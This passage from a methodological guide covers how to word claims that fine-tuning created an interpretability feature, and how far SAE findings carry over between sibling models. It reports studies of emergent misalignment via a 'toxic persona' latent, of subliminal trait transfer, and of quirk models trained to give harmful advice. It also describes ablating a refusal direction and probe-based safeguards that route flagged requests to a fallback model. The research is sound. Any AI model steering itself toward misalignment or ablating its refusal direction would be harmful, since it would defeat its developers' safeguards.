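Someone who has trained a large SAE on the layer could write, "Our SAE has 1.2 million latents that fired at least once in 100 million tokens," instead of claiming that the layer holds a million features. If evidence from other SAEs or artificial data suggests that many of these latents are duplicates or fragments, the paper should report that next to the count.

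## Claims that training caused a feature

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Researchers who compare a model before and after fine-tuning often find latents that seem to exist only afterwards, and may write that fine-tuning "introduced" or "created" a feature. This can mean that their search found the feature in the fine-tuned model but not in the original, that fine-tuning produced it, or that a particular part of the training data did.

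### Three comparisons

Each of these claims compares what happened with a different alternative. In the table, Y(M) is a measure of the feature in model M, such as the share of tokens in a fixed text on which a latent fires. M₀ is the starting model, M_D is the model after training on dataset D, and M_N is the model after the same run with the suspected data replaced by neutral data.

| Claim | Alternative | What to compare |
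|---|---|---|
| The search found the feature after training and not before | The same search on the starting model | The two search results |
| This training stage produced it | Stopping before the stage | Y(M_D) − Y(M₀) |
| These data produced it | The same run without them | Y(M_D) − Y(M_N) |

Whether a feature is detected depends on the search as well as the model. Two SAEs trained on the same model can share fewer than a third of their latents, so a latent may be missing from the starting model's dictionary by chance.

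A claim that a training stage produced a feature can be tested by comparing the model before and after the stage. A model's weights change only when someone trains it, so the starting model is what would exist without the stage. If the measure of the feature works equally well on both models, the difference in its results is the effect of the stage compared with no further training. A run of the same length on other data might have had the same effect, though. The word "produced" also suggests that the starting model lacked the feature entirely, which requires separate evidence.

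Testing the claim that particular data caused a feature requires training another model. No amount of measurement on the models before and after fine-tuning can replace that run.

### How a crosscoder can make an old concept look new

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for two models, with a separate decoder for each, so it seems well suited to finding new features. Researchers call a latent chat-only if its decoder vector in the base model has almost no length. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that many chat-only latents are artefacts of the L1 penalty, although earlier work had suggested that such latents are concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

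They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the score

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

where d_chat and d_base are the latent's directions in the two models. A latent counts as chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which means that its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

In the failure that Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the base model does use. Suppose that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and that a latent fires at 1 whenever the concept is present. In a simplified version of the loss, the crosscoder picks the length d of each direction to minimise

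(strength − d)² + λd

The best length is the strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the chat direction has length 0.6 and the base direction has length 0. Δ is then 1, so the latent counts as chat-only, although Δ would be 0.8 with the true strengths.

In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Suppose the concept's direction has length 1 in both models and the concept is present at strength 3. One shared latent has an L1 penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two separate latents, each writing to one model, have a total penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. Both solutions have the same penalty, but the second makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another.

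Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, so the models seem to use these concepts on different text. Fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses such a concept, but it did not create the concept's direction.

### The scaling test and the BatchTopK remedy

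To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues use a test called Latent Scaling. For each chat-only latent, they find the number β that best fits the latent's chat contribution to the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the latent's activation on input x, and h_base(x) is the base model's activation vector. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat, and ν is the ratio β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means that the base model has little activation along this direction when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 that it has about as much as the chat model.

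If both the latent and the concept are either on or off, β is the concept's strength multiplied by the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.7 could therefore mean that the concept is weaker in the base model or that it is present less often when the latent fires.

Two further ratios distinguish the two failures. If the latent fits the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the failure is Complete Shrinkage. If it fits the reconstruction, the failure is Latent Decoupling, in which other latents already represent the concept in the base model.

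A BatchTopK crosscoder should avoid both problems. It has no penalty on the length of a direction that could shrink a useful one to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which favours a shared latent over a decoupled pair because the pair counts as two. The table shows how many latents seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model and how many of those were false by the criterion ν > 0.6.

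| Models compared | L1: found | L1: false | BatchTopK: found | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | None found |
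| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | None found |

Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but BatchTopK found no latents there, so the rate isn't meaningful. The evidence for the remedy comes from the three comparisons between base and chat models, and it is strong. BatchTopK also found more latents that clearly pass the test. In Gemma, 301 had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. Only 134 latents counted as chat-only, so the cut-off of 0.9 missed more than half of those 301.

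The difference also shows up in behaviour. Minder and colleagues added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ into halves. Over the first nine tokens measured, the upper half reduced the gap by 50% and the lower half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ did no better than those with a low Δ, but ranking the latents by Latent Scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK did.

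A latent that passes the test is not necessarily new. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an existing one that now activates on different inputs. The test also checks only the chat direction, so it would not detect a concept that the base model represents along another direction.

Some chat-only latents may come from the format of the training data rather than its content. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mostly on the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Any chat data with these markers might produce similar latents, whatever the conversations are about.

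### Models with a known answer

BatchTopK tends to favour shared latents, so it can miss small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

‖(x_ft − x_base) − (D_ft − D_base)z‖²

Here x_ft and x_base are the activations of the fine-tuned and base models, and D_ft and D_base are their decoders. Only the latents reserved for differences, which make up 80% of the dictionary, contribute to this term. The training text includes answers written by each model, because the effects of fine-tuning are likely to appear in them.

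The team tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk. Six had learned to give harmful advice, two had learned a false fact, one gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the team took the three latents that leaned most strongly towards the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if the effect of steering with a latent and the texts that most activated it both matched the quirk.

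Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with a designated group of shared latents on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both numbers). The evidence was weakest for the preference for cats, where steering had little effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

Models are a strong test of a detection method when researchers already know roughly what fine-tuning changed in them. If the method finds nothing, it has missed the change. In ordinary training, researchers don't know in advance what changed, so an empty result could mean that nothing relevant changed or that the method failed.

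Tests on models fine-tuned to have a known quirk are a weaker guide to what a method will find after ordinary training. A narrow dataset with one conspicuous effect probably leaves a few prominent differences, while broad training changes many things at once, some of which may have no obvious name. A quirk is also easier to recognise in steered text when you know what it is. To reduce that problem, Kassem and colleagues gave the top texts and steered answers to a language model that had not been told the quirk. On most tasks, it inferred the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well as a rival method did.

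The ten successes are weak evidence about how often the method raises false alarms. Kassem and colleagues report a "false-positive" rate of 0%, but they use the term for models in which the method finds no relevant latent, which are misses. In most models, only the highest-ranked of the three candidates had a systematic effect. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the latents' decoder ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means a latent's decoder vectors are equally long in both models. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on every input. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on neutral data with different model seeds would be a harder test.

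Steering also produced many of the quirks in the base models. One fine-tuned model had learned that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues steered the model along the latent's direction. The base model's later layers could therefore already respond to that direction. This is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning built the whole mechanism. It doesn't prove that the base model used the direction on normal text, since steering can work through a normally inactive route.

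### What tracking across checkpoints shows

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to narrow down when a feature appeared. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for features related to grammar, using crosscoders trained on checkpoints taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. It compares each latent's estimated effect on the correct answer across these checkpoints, which shows when the latent matters for a task as well as when its direction appears.

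Suppose a latent has no effect after 1 billion training tokens and a large one after 4 billion. The feature may have formed because of the text in that interval, because the model needed more training on text it had already seen, or because another feature that it depends on had only just developed. A change in the learning rate could have the same result. All of these explanations predict the same sequence of measurements, so more checkpoints would date the change more precisely without showing its cause.

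When a change appears to happen during training depends on how it is measured. Yang tracked a network as it learned modular arithmetic, using an indicator based on how spread out its internal states were. The indicator had already changed by step 100, about 8,400 steps before the network's accuracy on new examples changed. To find out what controlled the delay, Yang varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Across six settings, stronger weight decay led to an earlier transition, and none of the three runs without weight decay made the transition. Together, these runs support a causal claim about weight decay that a single run could not.

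Changes in an SAE during its own training can also look like changes in the model. In Yang's SAEs for Pythia-160M, latents were ranked by how consistently they fired on one part of speech after 5% of the SAE's training. By the end of training, the top 10% had an average consistency score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom 10%. The model was fixed throughout, so a latent can emerge during an SAE's training without any change in the model.

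Stage-wise model diffing is designed to limit this problem. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes retraining the same SAE on each new checkpoint's activations while keeping the numbering of its latents, so that latent 500 should represent the same thing throughout. Researchers can then measure how far each latent's decoder direction has rotated.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study how Llama 3.1 8B changed when it became part of a model that also processes images. The paper selects latents that responded to images and were in the lowest 25% for cosine similarity with their original direction. About 5% of all latents qualified. These are good candidates for further study, but the 5% figure is not an estimate of how much fine-tuning changed the model, because there would be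 a lowest 25% even if every latent had barely changed. Researchers could get a baseline by continuing to train the SAE on the original model, where any change in a latent's direction would come from the additional SAE training.

Crosscoders trained on a series of models need the same checks as those trained on two models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow features through a sequence of tasks, with a penalty on decoder norms like the one that causes Complete Shrinkage. If a latent's direction disappears after the third task, the model may have lost the feature, or the penalty may have removed from the crosscoder a direction that the model still uses weakly.

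### The toxic persona latent

Betley and co-workers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated why in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 incorrect answers in one area, such as health or car maintenance, and again saw malicious answers to unrelated questions. For instance, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

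The team used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from pre-training text. They ran the models before and after fine-tuning on the same 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was latent 10, which they named the "toxic persona" latent because it fired on quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

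Steering along latent 10 made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering against it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning created the feature. The result in the original GPT-4o is evidence against that, because the direction affected the model's answers before any fine-tuning on the incorrect answers.

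Wang and colleagues provide separate evidence that the incorrect data raised the latent's activation. As a control, they fine-tuned GPT-4o from the same starting weights on a similar dataset of correct answers in the same areas. The change in latent 10 separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. Part of this success is due to selection, since the team had ranked the latents by their average rise in nine of the misaligned models. The models trained on subtly incorrect advice are a fairer test because the team did not use them in that ranking.

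The best evidence comes from an experiment that kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect answers. Latent 10's activation rose substantially when only 5% of answers were incorrect, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of answers were incorrect for health advice and 75% for code. Because the amount of data stayed the same, the length of training can't explain the pattern.

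Wang and colleagues write that fine-tuning "amplified" personas that the model may have learned in pre-training. "Amplified" fits the evidence better than "created". However, an SAE trained before fine-tuning is unlikely to contain a latent for something the model learned only during fine-tuning. The study therefore shows that an existing latent became more active, but it wasn't designed to detect new features and can't rule them out.

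The claim about pre-training is also untested. To show that villains' speech in the pre-training text produced the persona, researchers would have to pre-train a model without that text, which would be very expensive for a model like GPT-4o.

The team did test the effect of removing a different stage. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and the incorrect answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Safety training was therefore not necessary for the effect. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, the result was different. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary one. The effect of a training stage can thus depend on what follows it. (These comparisons measured behaviour, not latent 10.)

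Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what behaviour to look for, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that the original SAE still worked.

### An adequate design

A study that aims to show that certain data produced or strengthened a feature should include the following:

- All runs start from the same weights. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, one Gemma 3 1B model was the starting point for separate runs on four tasks. A change that appears in all four runs is probably not specific to any one task.
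- A control run uses neutral data, with the same number of steps, the same settings and the same format. If the suspected data consist of chats, the neutral data should too, or the turn markers alone could cause a difference.
- A removal run replaces the suspected examples with neutral ones. Simply deleting them would also shorten the training.
- Each version of the data gets several runs with different model seeds, because the unit of replication here is a fine-tuned model.
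- The measurement uses the same text for every model, and the researchers repeat it with several SAEs.

The choice of SAE can favour one model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) studies image generators that developers have edited to remove a concept. Its SAE learns only from the original model and is then applied to both the original and edited models, so the edit can't influence which latents it learns. This is a good way to measure changes in existing features, but such an SAE may have no latent for a new one. An SAE trained only on the final model has the opposite bias. Researchers looking for new features could train SAEs on activations from all the models in equal amounts.

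Removing training data can also fail to reveal a cause, just as ablating one of two redundant latents can fail to reveal an effect. If insecure code and bad medical advice can each strengthen a latent on its own, removing only one changes little, so researchers also need runs that contain only one of the two.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A latent's firing rate on a fixed text is:

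| Model | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2% |
| After fine-tuning on the suspected dataset | 1.4% |
| After a control run of equal length on neutral data | 0.9% |

Fine-tuning raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points, but the control run on neutral data raised it by 0.7. The effect specific to the dataset is therefore 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 points.

Suppose these rates are averages over five model seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two fine-tuned groups is 0.2 × √(2/5) = 0.13, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 points. With only one model of each kind, the researchers couldn't estimate the variation between seeds, so they wouldn't know whether that variation alone could explain the 0.5-point difference.

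A yes-or-no measure would hide all of this. If the researchers counted the latent as present when it fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, they would find it absent before fine-tuning and present after both the fine-tuning and the control run. By that measure, the suspected dataset made no difference.

Suppose that a tenth of the dataset is insecure code. In a removal run, the researchers replace the code with neutral examples and the rate ends at 1.0%, so the code accounts for 0.4 points, given the rest of the dataset. This is an average effect for the recipe and need not hold for a particular model. Even if the researchers reuse a model's seed, replacing some examples alters every later step of training, so the two runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the code.

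### From "was detected after" to "was caused by"

The sentences below use the numbers from the example and become stronger from top to bottom.

| Sentence | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "The latent was detected after fine-tuning." | An SAE that covers the final model |
| "We found the latent after fine-tuning but not before." | The same search on both models, repeated SAEs, and a check such as Latent Scaling |
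| "The latent became more active between these two checkpoints." | The same SAE and text at both checkpoints |
| "Compared with no further training, fine-tuning raised the firing rate by 1.2 points." | The same measurements, with this stage as the only training between them |
| "This dataset raised the firing rate by 0.5 points more than neutral data did." | Control runs of equal length from the same weights, with several model seeds |
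| "An increase of 0.4 points was caused by the insecure code in the dataset." | Removal runs with several model seeds, and similar results from repeated SAEs |

The claim that fine-tuning created a feature also requires evidence about the starting model. In the example, the latent already fired on 0.2% of tokens before fine-tuning, so even the full set of runs would support only the claim that fine-tuning strengthened the feature. If the rate had been zero, the researchers would still have to look for the feature in other directions and layers of the starting model, and test whether steering that model could already produce the behaviour.

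## Claims about sibling models

Sibling models share weights, an ancestor, a teacher or a training recipe. Researchers rarely study every sibling. They train an SAE on one model and then write about others, which may be newer, closed or too expensive to examine. How far a finding about one model applies to another depends on which of these the two share.

### Kinds of sibling

| Relationship | What the models share | What a finding in one supports about the other |
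|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different safeguards or prompts | Everything inside the model | The latent behaves the same way on the same input, although the two products may not |
| Base model and its fine-tuned version | Starting weights, and roughly the same coordinates | The direction is worth testing, but when it is active and what it does may have changed |
| Two fine-tunes of one base | An ancestor, and roughly the same coordinates | Both may have kept a feature of the base, but neither need have what the other learned later |
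| Same recipe, different model seed | Data and architecture, but not weights or coordinates | The recipe can produce the feature |
| Two sizes in one family | Much of the data and recipe | The information is probably readable, but its use needs a separate test |
| Teacher and distilled student (a model trained to imitate the teacher's outputs) | Some behaviour, and sometimes an ancestor | The student may produce the same outputs by other means |

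Two models can be related in more than one way. For example, a student may also start from its teacher's base model. The two then share coordinates, so researchers can apply one model's SAE to the other without a learned map.

### One model under two names

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, "sharing identical model weights". Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

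Mythos and Fable use the same model weights, so an SAE finding about the model in one also applies to the model in the other. On the same tokens, the same latents fire and ablating them has the same effect, apart from rounding. Any difference between the two products must come from something other than the weights.

A response attributed to Fable can come from another model's weights. In Fable's cyber safeguards, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, and a separate language model then helps decide what to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. The classifiers fired consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company didn't report separate cyber results for Fable, whose performance on those tests is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. Comparing Fable with Mythos on such tasks would therefore mostly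 compare Opus 4.8 with Mythos.

On Anthropic's claude.ai site, safety instructions in the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's message) improved the model's handling of harmful requests without changing its weights.

A less obvious case is Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, and Anthropic doesn't give a cause for the gap. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about two standard errors of the difference. Either chance or the safeguards could explain it, since some of the tasks involve computational biology. If a fallback model did 30 points worse on flagged tasks, flags on 17% of the tasks would be enough to produce the gap. A log of which model answered each request would help to identify the cause.

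Extra safeguards can make some scores worse. When Anthropic audited the products with their safeguards on, falling back to another model caused small regressions on several measures of alignment, because that model was sometimes less aligned than Fable.

How often fallback happens depends on the requests. Anthropic released the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way and said that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of that model, reports a fallback rate of 100% on the coding benchmark ProgramBench. Even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

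Models with the same name can also have different weights. For the 5.1 release, Anthropic examined the model's internals with a tool that describes activations in words, but took all the activations from an early snapshot. The results are evidence about that snapshot, which is closely related to the released model, and applying them to the final weights requires a further inference.

### Using a base model's SAE on its fine-tuned version

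Training a new SAE for every fine-tuned version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to reuse the base model's SAE. In 2024, early tests on Mistral 7B gave encouraging results. The base SAE explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2% for an SAE trained on the chat model. When SAE reconstructions replaced the activations, the chat model's next-token prediction loss was 1.80 with the base SAE and 1.78 with its own, compared with 1.70 without any SAE.

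The figures above exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. With those tokens included, the base SAE explained only 32.2% of the variance. Training it on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations raised that to 65.4%. In the same tests, the SAEs for the first generation of Gemma 2B didn't transfer between the base and chat models at all, probably because fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual.

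Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a broader test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models, using ordinary pre-training text, and measured the unexplained variance in three steps:

1. Base model on pre-training text.
2. Base model on chat text, which raised the unexplained variance by about 5%.
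3. Chat model on chat text, which added another 2–3%.

(These are probably percentage points.) Most of the loss therefore came from changing the text rather than the model. A researcher who compared only the first and last steps would overestimate how much fine-tuning had altered the activations. In the Qwen models, the SAEs lost very little at any step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

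They then compared which latents were used in the reconstructions. They ran identical pre-training text through both versions of each model and kept the tokens on which the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. The ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, so with 100 latents active per model, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

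Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift, and doesn't need to create new ones. The overlap figures are good evidence that different latents fire, but weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model has no new features. On the same tokens, the SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Much of that may be ordinary reconstruction error, but it is large enough to include a new feature that the SAE misses. It would also help to know how much the active latents differ between two base-model activations that are as far apart as the base and fine-tuned activations, since a TopK SAE can switch latents after a small change in its input.

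### What good reconstruction leaves open

An SAE can reconstruct a sibling's activations perfectly while its labels become wrong. Take the four-latent SAE from the beginning, which keeps two latents active. Suppose that in the base model, latent 1 writes (1, 0, 0) and fires on French, and latent 2 writes (0, 1, 0) and fires on legal text. Fine-tuning then adds a feature for refusals along (0.8, 0.6, 0). When that feature is present at strength 5, the activation vector is (4, 3, 0). The SAE reconstructs it exactly as

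4 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0)

The error is zero, yet the labels "French" and "legal text" are both wrong here, and no latent stands for refusals.

A latent's effect can change even if its meaning doesn't, because fine-tuning also alters the layers after the SAE. If those layers compute 2x₁ in the base model and x₂ in the chat model, ablating latent 1 changes the base model's output but not the chat model's. Reconstruction error is the same in both cases.

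Differences in activation scale can also mislead comparisons. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and an encoder value of 0.9 on some token. If larger activations after fine-tuning multiply that value by 1.2, it becomes 1.08 and the latent fires, even though the concept has not changed.

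The best evidence that these problems occur in practice is a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, also by Galichin and colleagues. They applied the same base SAE to both versions of the model and, for each version, picked the 64 latents whose activation rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The two lists shared only five latents.

The team then combined each list into a single direction, fitted as closely as possible to the chat model's known refusal direction, and intervened on the chat model.

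| | Latents picked in the chat model | Latents picked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after ablating the direction (from 100%) | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | About 50% | Under 5% |

So a researcher who found the "harmful request" latents in the base model and assumed that they controlled refusal in the chat model would have chosen mostly the wrong ones. Some of the mismatch may come from prompt format, because the team read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template, which the base model lacks. The study also covers only one behaviour in one model. Still, this SAE passed the reconstruction test, and that result didn't show which latents would matter.

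### "Found in the sibling, so present here"

Suppose a team finds a flattery latent in one fine-tuned model, A, and concludes that B, another fine-tune of the same base, has the feature too. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The latent captures a feature of A.
2. A got the feature from something that B shares.
3. B's own training left the feature in place.
4. The feature does the same job in B.

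The evidence for premise 1 is the same as for any single model. If the two models have identical weights, premises 2 to 4 hold automatically, at least for the same inputs. For every other kind of sibling, someone has to check them.

The obvious way to check premise 2 is to look for the feature in the base model. The toxic persona direction could already influence GPT-4o before the fine-tuning that made the model misaligned, so other fine-tunes of GPT-4o might well share it. A latent that fires on the markers between conversation turns is less likely to be shared, because B may have learned a different chat format or none.

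Premise 3 can fail even when the base model has the feature, as the refusal lists show. A direction may remain after fine-tuning but activate on different text.

Premise 4 is the hardest to carry over. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on Pythia-70m's activations and used them on Pythia-160m's, after mapping those activations into the smaller model's coordinates. Without retraining, the classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on the larger model, on average over eight datasets. Steering, which tests effects, was less reliable, since the language vectors that the team moved between two sizes of Gemma worked for only some languages. (The two tests used different model families, so they aren't a direct comparison.)

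It is also unsafe to infer that a feature is absent from a sibling model because it was not found there. For example, many latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B appeared to be specific to the chat model but were not.

If B's weights are available, testing B is usually easier than defending all four premises. The team can then use a finding in A to decide where to look first in B.

### "Found in both siblings, so universal"

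Sibling models are not independent replications, so a team that tests B and finds the latent there too can't conclude that language models in general have it.

Suppose we are comparing two hypotheses, that every pre-training run produces a certain feature and that only 30% of runs do. Suppose also that fine-tuning preserves the feature 95% of the time and never creates it, and that our search never makes a mistake. If we find the feature in A, its base must have it. B has the same base, so the probability of finding the feature in B as well is now 95% under both hypotheses, and finding it there doesn't favour either one.

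Testing a fine-tuned model from a new pre-training run would be far more informative. The probability of finding the feature there is 95% under the first hypothesis (universality) and 28.5% (0.30 × 95%) under the second, so a positive result would favour universality by a factor of 3.3.

The same problem affects averages. If a share ρ of the variance in some measurement comes from the base model, then n fine-tunes of that base are worth

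n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.8, ten fine-tunes are worth about 1.2, and no number of them can be worth more than 1.25. They are proper replications for a narrower claim, such as "fine-tunes of this base usually keep the feature", because there the unit of replication is a fine-tuning run.

Using one SAE on both siblings adds another dependence, because any gap that absorption has left in a latent will probably appear in both.

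Models trained with different seeds are better replications, but they still share a training recipe and training text. Unrelated models from different companies are closer to independent, but they may have learned from similar web pages or from each other's outputs. Anthropic, for example, lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training data for Fable and Mythos 5.1. Ognev and colleagues also attached post-trained models to their frozen dictionary. Anyone counting how many attached models use a latent should treat each family of siblings as roughly one model.

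### When a shared origin carries a trait

A common origin can strongly affect what one model learns from another's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and co-workers trained a student model on filtered number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls. The student came to prefer owls too, although the data contained nothing about animals. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

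A little calculus explains why shared starting weights help. Let the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change Δ. On some input, its output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with Δ is

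Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on *any* input therefore can't push the student, to first order, against the direction in which the teacher changed. A student with other starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee is gone.

For example, suppose a model's output on number prompts is w₁ + w₂ and its liking for owls is w₂. The teacher starts at (0, 0) and raises w₂ to 1, so its output on numbers is also 1. A student that starts at (0, 0) and learns to output 1 on numbers moves both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5), so it acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls. In an unrelated model, the liking might depend on a third weight that training on the numbers doesn't change.

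This makes it harder to treat a student as independent of its teacher. If both have a latent for some trait, the student may have acquired the trait from the teacher even if the trait was filtered out of the training text.

A shared feature may not have been inherited, because the student's base model may already have had it. Galichin and colleagues cite work by Ward and co-workers on backtracking, where a reasoning model goes back and corrects itself. According to that work, a direction that induces backtracking already exists in the base model, and reasoning training amplifies it. To claim that "the smaller model inherited this feature from its teacher", researchers would need to measure the student before distillation and compare it with a control student that started from the same weights but learned from a different teacher.

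### Wording for each relationship

The supported sentences below assume that someone has done the tests they mention. Apart from the first row, the numbers and results are invented.

| Case | Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | "Fable 5.1 has learned to avoid cyber tasks that Mythos 5.1 will do." | "The two share their weights. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers cyber requests that Fable's classifiers flag." |
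| Base and fine-tuned | "The base SAE reconstructs the chat model well, so its labels apply there." | "We rechecked 50 of the base SAE's labels on the chat model, and 41 still predicted when the latent fires." |
| Two fine-tunes | "Both models have the latent, so it is universal." | "Both fine-tunes kept a latent that we also found in their common base." |
| Another model seed | "Models trained this way have the feature." | "We found a matching latent in four of five models that differed only in the model's seed." |
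| Two sizes | "The large model uses the same feature as the small one." | "A probe from the small model also reads the property in the large one, through a linear map. We did not test its effect." |
| Teacher and student | "The student inherited the feature." | "The latent's firing rate rose by 0.8 points more with this teacher than with a control teacher, over five students each." |
| Sibling not tested | "The result also holds for the newer version." | "We did not test the newer version. It has the same base, so we would look for the latent there first." |
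| No difference found | "Fine-tuning left the feature unchanged." | "The firing rate changed by 0.1 points (90% interval −0.3 to 0.5), which is within our margin of 1 point. We did not compare the latent's effects." |
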